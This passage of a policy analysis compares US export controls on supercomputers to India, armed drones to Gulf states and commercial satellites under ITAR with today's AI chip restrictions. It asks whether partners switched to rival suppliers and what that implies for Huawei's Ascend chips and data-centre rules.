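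Washington never formally refused to let India buy a second Cray computer. Formal refusals were rare. In fiscal year 1995, the Commerce Department approved 395 applications to export powerful computers and denied one, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. India's purchase fell through because of delay, which was also one of the UAE's main complaints about AI chips.

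#### PARAM

India had started building its own machine well before the second sale collapsed. In August 1988 the government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) with about $12 million for three years. Patnaik, who worked at the institute that had ordered the second Cray, says in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* that the main reasons were the delays in getting the first Cray and a belief that India could develop the technology itself.

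In August 1991, C-DAC delivered PARAM, the computer India built in response to American limits. PARAM split each calculation among 256 small processors, an approach called parallel processing. C-DAC imported the chips and developed everything else. PARAM could in theory do about a billion operations per second, but in practice it reached only 100–200 million. The next version relied on a faster chip from Intel, an American company.

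PARAM's big advantage was its price of about $350,000, compared with $10 million for a basic Cray. It had 14 buyers by early 1993, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany. Auerbach reported that the latest version was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had ordered. If that figure compares theoretical speeds, it probably overstates PARAM's actual performance.

Lisa Kjaer, Cray's director of international trade, said the US government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, thought India's need to build its own computer vindicated the policy. Both could have been right, because Kjaer was concerned about lost sales and Milhollin about making weapons work more difficult.

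PARAM did not become much of a rival, though. In 1998 GAO reported that India made few supercomputers and that these were less powerful than American, Japanese and European ones. India also kept buying American machines. It received 19 between January 1996 and September 1997, and US officials said one shipped in 1996 went to the Indian Institute of Science, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998). PARAM gave India a second source of computing power and probably some bargaining power, but it did not replace American computers.

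#### The four tiers

In October 1995 President Clinton announced a system that sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Exports to tier 1, mostly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences. Poland was one of 106 countries in tier 2. India and Israel were in tier 3 with China and Russia, and tier 4 was under a near-embargo.

The US assessed countries on six criteria, including weapons programmes, export controls and overall relations with Washington. India and Israel both had nuclear programmes outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their placement in tier 3 in 1995 was easier to explain than their placement in Tier 2 of the Diffusion Framework.

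In 1989 the US refused to let Cray sell a supercomputer to Israel's Technion because the university did research on nuclear-capable missiles. In November 1994 the US approved nine machines for Israeli universities, including a small IBM for the Technion, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. Five agencies had argued over the largest sale for months. Cray promised safeguards, but one American official called them "just a fig leaf" because skilled scientists could get around them.

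The tier system measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table shows the main changes to the level above which exporters needed a licence. Most of the figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress.

| Announced | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
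| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | Merged into tier 1 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | – | 190,000 |

American officials believed PARAM ran at about 2,000 MTOPS, though India had not let them test it. From 1996, a civilian buyer in India could import an American computer with more than three times that speed without a licence.

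#### Why did the limits keep rising?

Ordinary computers kept catching up with the limits. By 2004 a new desktop ran at 6,000–12,000 MTOPS, roughly the level at which a Polish buyer had needed a licence in 1996. Users could also link unrestricted computers into clusters. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the latest tier 3 limit, and included a photograph of one in India.

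The computer industry had also lobbied for looser rules. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) describes the early Clinton years as an almost unbroken run of victories for supporters of looser rules. In 1993 a Sun Microsystems executive complained that American companies were losing customers to Taiwanese and Korean competitors outside the control system.

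There is less evidence that foreign rivals were taking sales of the faster machines. Japan, the main competitor, had coordinated its controls with the United States since 1984. GAO said in testimony, also titled *Export Controls*, that American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in tier 3. It also thought the government had not properly justified the looser limits. IT World Canada reported that GAO made the same criticism of the 2002 increase, saying it relied too much on evidence from industry groups.

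GAO's two findings are compatible. Tier 3 buyers had few foreign supercomputers to choose from, but they could get around the limits with ordinary American parts.

### Armed drones

The US refused for years to sell its best armed drones to most countries, including close partners. One reason was the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement from 1987 that now has 35 members. Under its guidelines, exporters should normally refuse to sell missiles and drones able to carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres.

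American officials also worried that governments might use drones to suppress unrest, or that sales in the Middle East would erode Israel's military advantage, according to *Unable to Buy U.S. Military Drones, Allies Place Orders With China* (2017), a newspaper article copied on the blog China Watch Canada. At the time, Britain was reportedly the only foreign country that had flown armed Predators and Reapers, the main American models.

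#### Buying from China

China is not a member of the regime and had similar aircraft to sell. It sold the UAE at least five Wing Loong I drones in 2011, according to Defense News (2021). In 2017 the UAE received its first Wing Loong IIs, a more advanced model, and it also bought 500 missiles to arm them. Saudi Arabia bought two CH-4s in 2014 and planned to build up to 300 Wing Loongs under licence, according to Defense.info's *UAV Sales to the Middle East*.

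The South China Morning Post's *China fills gap left by US in Middle East military drone market*, which summarises a British think tank's study, reports that Iraq and the UAE both bought Chinese drones after failing to complete deals for American Predators. No public AI chip sale provides such clear evidence of buyers turning to China after failing to get an American product.

The Chinese aircraft were good enough to use in combat. Defense News describes the CH-4 and the Wing Loong I as roughly similar to the Predator, which the US had by then phased out. Iraq's air force reported more than 260 strikes against Islamic State with its CH-4s. But Iraq had trouble keeping them working, and Jordan put its own CH-4s up for sale.

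#### Did the refusals cause the sales?

The Mitchell Institute (2021), an American air power think tank, says the missile guidelines created a "market vacuum" that China exploited. It also warns that China could gain a lasting advantage because buyers keep drones for decades. But Chinese drones were also much cheaper, so some countries might have chosen them even if American ones had been available.

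*The Sky's the Limit* (2025), a study by India's Takshashila Institution, counts about 18 countries that have bought Chinese armed drones and names Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Egypt as the main buyers. Of these, only Pakistan is a major buyer of Chinese weapons in general. That supports the Mitchell Institute's explanation, because the other three went to China for the type of weapon that the US would not sell them. But it weakens the warning about lasting advantage, because more than a decade of drone sales had not made those three major customers for other Chinese arms.

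#### Did buyers return?

The United States has eased its drone policy several times since 2018, but the Gulf states have not clearly returned to buying American drones. In January 2021 the UAE agreed to buy 18 armed MQ-9Bs, a newer version of the Reaper, along with F-35 fighters. It suspended the talks that December, citing the cost and American restrictions on how it could use the aircraft.

In 2025 the US said it would review drone exports much as it reviews fighter jet exports. An official told Reuters the aim was to lead the market "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. Army Recognition's *US drone policy reform confronts Chinese UAV influence and reinforces allied defense* reports that Saudi Arabia and the UAE were still interested, but buyers must still accept monitoring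 and limits on which weapons the drones carry. Neither country appears to have received armed American drones.

The Emirati experience suggests that a partner can own Chinese equipment and still want American equipment. But having an alternative makes it easier to reject Washington's conditions. Partners could also buy from Turkey, as Saudi Arabia did when it ordered Akıncı drones in 2023.

### Commercial satellites

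In March 1999 the US put commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons exports. They had been under looser Commerce Department rules since 1996. Congress ordered the change after two American companies allegedly helped China find out why Chinese rockets carrying their satellites had failed. Congress feared that the same knowledge would improve Chinese missiles.

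Under ITAR, a foreign product that contained a controlled American part was itself controlled, as the law firm Milbank explains in *ITAR Reform*. One such part could stop a European company from launching its satellite on a Chinese rocket. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, which it said had no controlled American parts. The first was launched on a Chinese rocket in April 2005.

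#### The fall in market share

American satellite makers lost market share after 1999, but estimates of how much vary. A 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory put the US share of satellite manufacturing at 63% in 1996–98 and 41% in 2002–05. The Space Review reports a fall from 83% to 50% and says export controls were a significant cause but not the only one. In the 2007 study, companies blamed licensing problems for $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, equal to about 17% of US foreign sales at the time. The companies wanted looser rules, so they had a reason to report large losses.

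Satellite Today (2000) doubted early on that anyone could separate the effects of the controls from those of other causes. It still described the controls as clearly hurting the industry, and noted that buyers saw American suppliers as harder to deal with.

#### The case against blaming ITAR

The main sceptical study is Hoffner's *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (CSIS, 2020). Statistics count a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. Hoffner points out that many of the satellites behind the high American share of 1996–98 were therefore ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied. A comparison with those years does not show what happened when the US went from loose rules to strict ones.

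ITAR-free satellites also had little to do with the fall up to 2005, because the first one did not count as revenue until that year. The collapse of the dot-com boom, which bankrupted the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar, better explains part of the fall.

By 2013 the American share had reached 69%, higher than in 1996–98, although satellites were still under ITAR. The French manufacturer, by then part of Thales Alenia Space, had dropped its "ITAR-free" line, and the State Department had found controlled American parts in the most profitable model in that line.

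Hoffner makes a strong case that the damage to American satellite makers was temporary and that people exaggerated ITAR's part in it. But nobody knows how high the American share would have been without the controls, and Hoffner accepts that licensing costs do limit the market. A recovery in satellite sales is also weak evidence that parts makers recovered. In a 2014 government survey, 257 respondents said the export rules had encouraged foreign companies to design out American parts or avoid buying them.

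The State and Defense departments concluded in 2011 that the US could take commercial satellites off the weapons list without threatening national security, provided it kept some conditions, according to Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). President Obama signed a law repealing the 1999 change in January 2013, according to the Office of Space Commerce, and the new rules took effect in November 2014. The ban on sales to China stayed in place.

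### How do AI chips compare?

Under a long-standing test in US law, foreign competition makes an export control pointless if restricted countries can freely get a product of comparable quality, in sufficient quantity, from outside the United States. The table splits this test into three questions and adds a fourth, whether buyers could use American and rival products at the same time.

| | Was there a rival product? | Was it good enough? | Could the supplier deliver enough? | Could buyers use both? |
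|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers in India | Yes, PARAM from 1991 | For some scientific work | A few dozen by 1996 | Yes |
| Armed drones in the Gulf | Yes, from China | Yes, with some reliability problems | Yes | Yes |
| Communications satellites | Yes, from Europe | Yes | A small number | Yes, but not American parts in an ITAR-free satellite |
| AI chips in 2026 | Yes, Huawei's Ascend | For running many models, less so for training large ones | Not so far | Technically yes, but with legal risk |

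The Gulf drone purchases are the only earlier case with a clear yes in every column, and the only one in which partners bought large amounts of Chinese equipment. Three cases cannot establish a rule, especially since people tend to remember the controls that seemed to backfire. Still, the cases fit the argument that partners with a grievance switch suppliers only when another supplier can deliver.

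Goswami (2026) reaches a similar view in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, which examines nuclear, space, defence and computing technology. Goswami argues that denial works only if several countries jointly control the supply chain, the target cannot easily adapt, and it has no other partners. Supercomputer controls met the first condition fairly well because Japan cooperated, but drone controls did not, because China was outside the missile regime. For AI chips, Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands help the US control the supply chain, but China is outside that group and trying to catch up.

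Goswami also argues that countries such as India can turn denial into a long-term advantage. PARAM did train engineers and lower prices, but the advantage has been limited. Almost 40 years after India started the project, the country's national AI programme runs mainly on foreign GPUs.

#### Where the comparison fails

A handful of drones can change what an air force can do. A handful of AI chips can run a ministry's chatbot, but training a competitive model takes thousands. China therefore needed far less manufacturing capacity to become a serious drone supplier than it needs to compete with Nvidia abroad. The drone case is a better guide to small government AI systems than to a 5,000-megawatt campus.

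India could build its PARAM supercomputer because the US restricted finished supercomputers more tightly than the chips inside them. The US now restricts AI chips themselves, so a country cannot get around the limits in the same way. The country could link many weaker, unrestricted chips, but that would use more electricity and make large training runs harder.

The satellite makers' solution would also be harder to copy with AI chips. Alcatel only had to find parts from other countries, and its best-known satellite model still turned out to contain American ones. The foreign direct product rule can cover even an AI chip with no American parts, so a chip free of US control would need a separate set of design tools and factory machines.

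Buying from both the US and China is also riskier with AI chips than it was with drones. The UAE flew Chinese Wing Loongs alongside American F-16s without breaking any US law. But BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls, so a company that adds them to its Nvidia chips takes a legal risk.

Lost sales may matter for less time with AI chips than with communications satellites, because data centres replace AI chips after three to five years, while a satellite can work for 15. A partner that buys Huawei chips in 2027 could return to Nvidia by about 2031, although it would have to adapt its software again.

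The supercomputer limits also show how quickly a fixed limit goes out of date. The US raised the tier 3 limit for civilian buyers 27-fold in just over six years. The November 2026 rule on data centres with Chinese customers also sets a fixed limit on computing power. Unless BIS raises it, it will allow fewer chips as chips improve, and data-centre operators will have more reason to complain every year.
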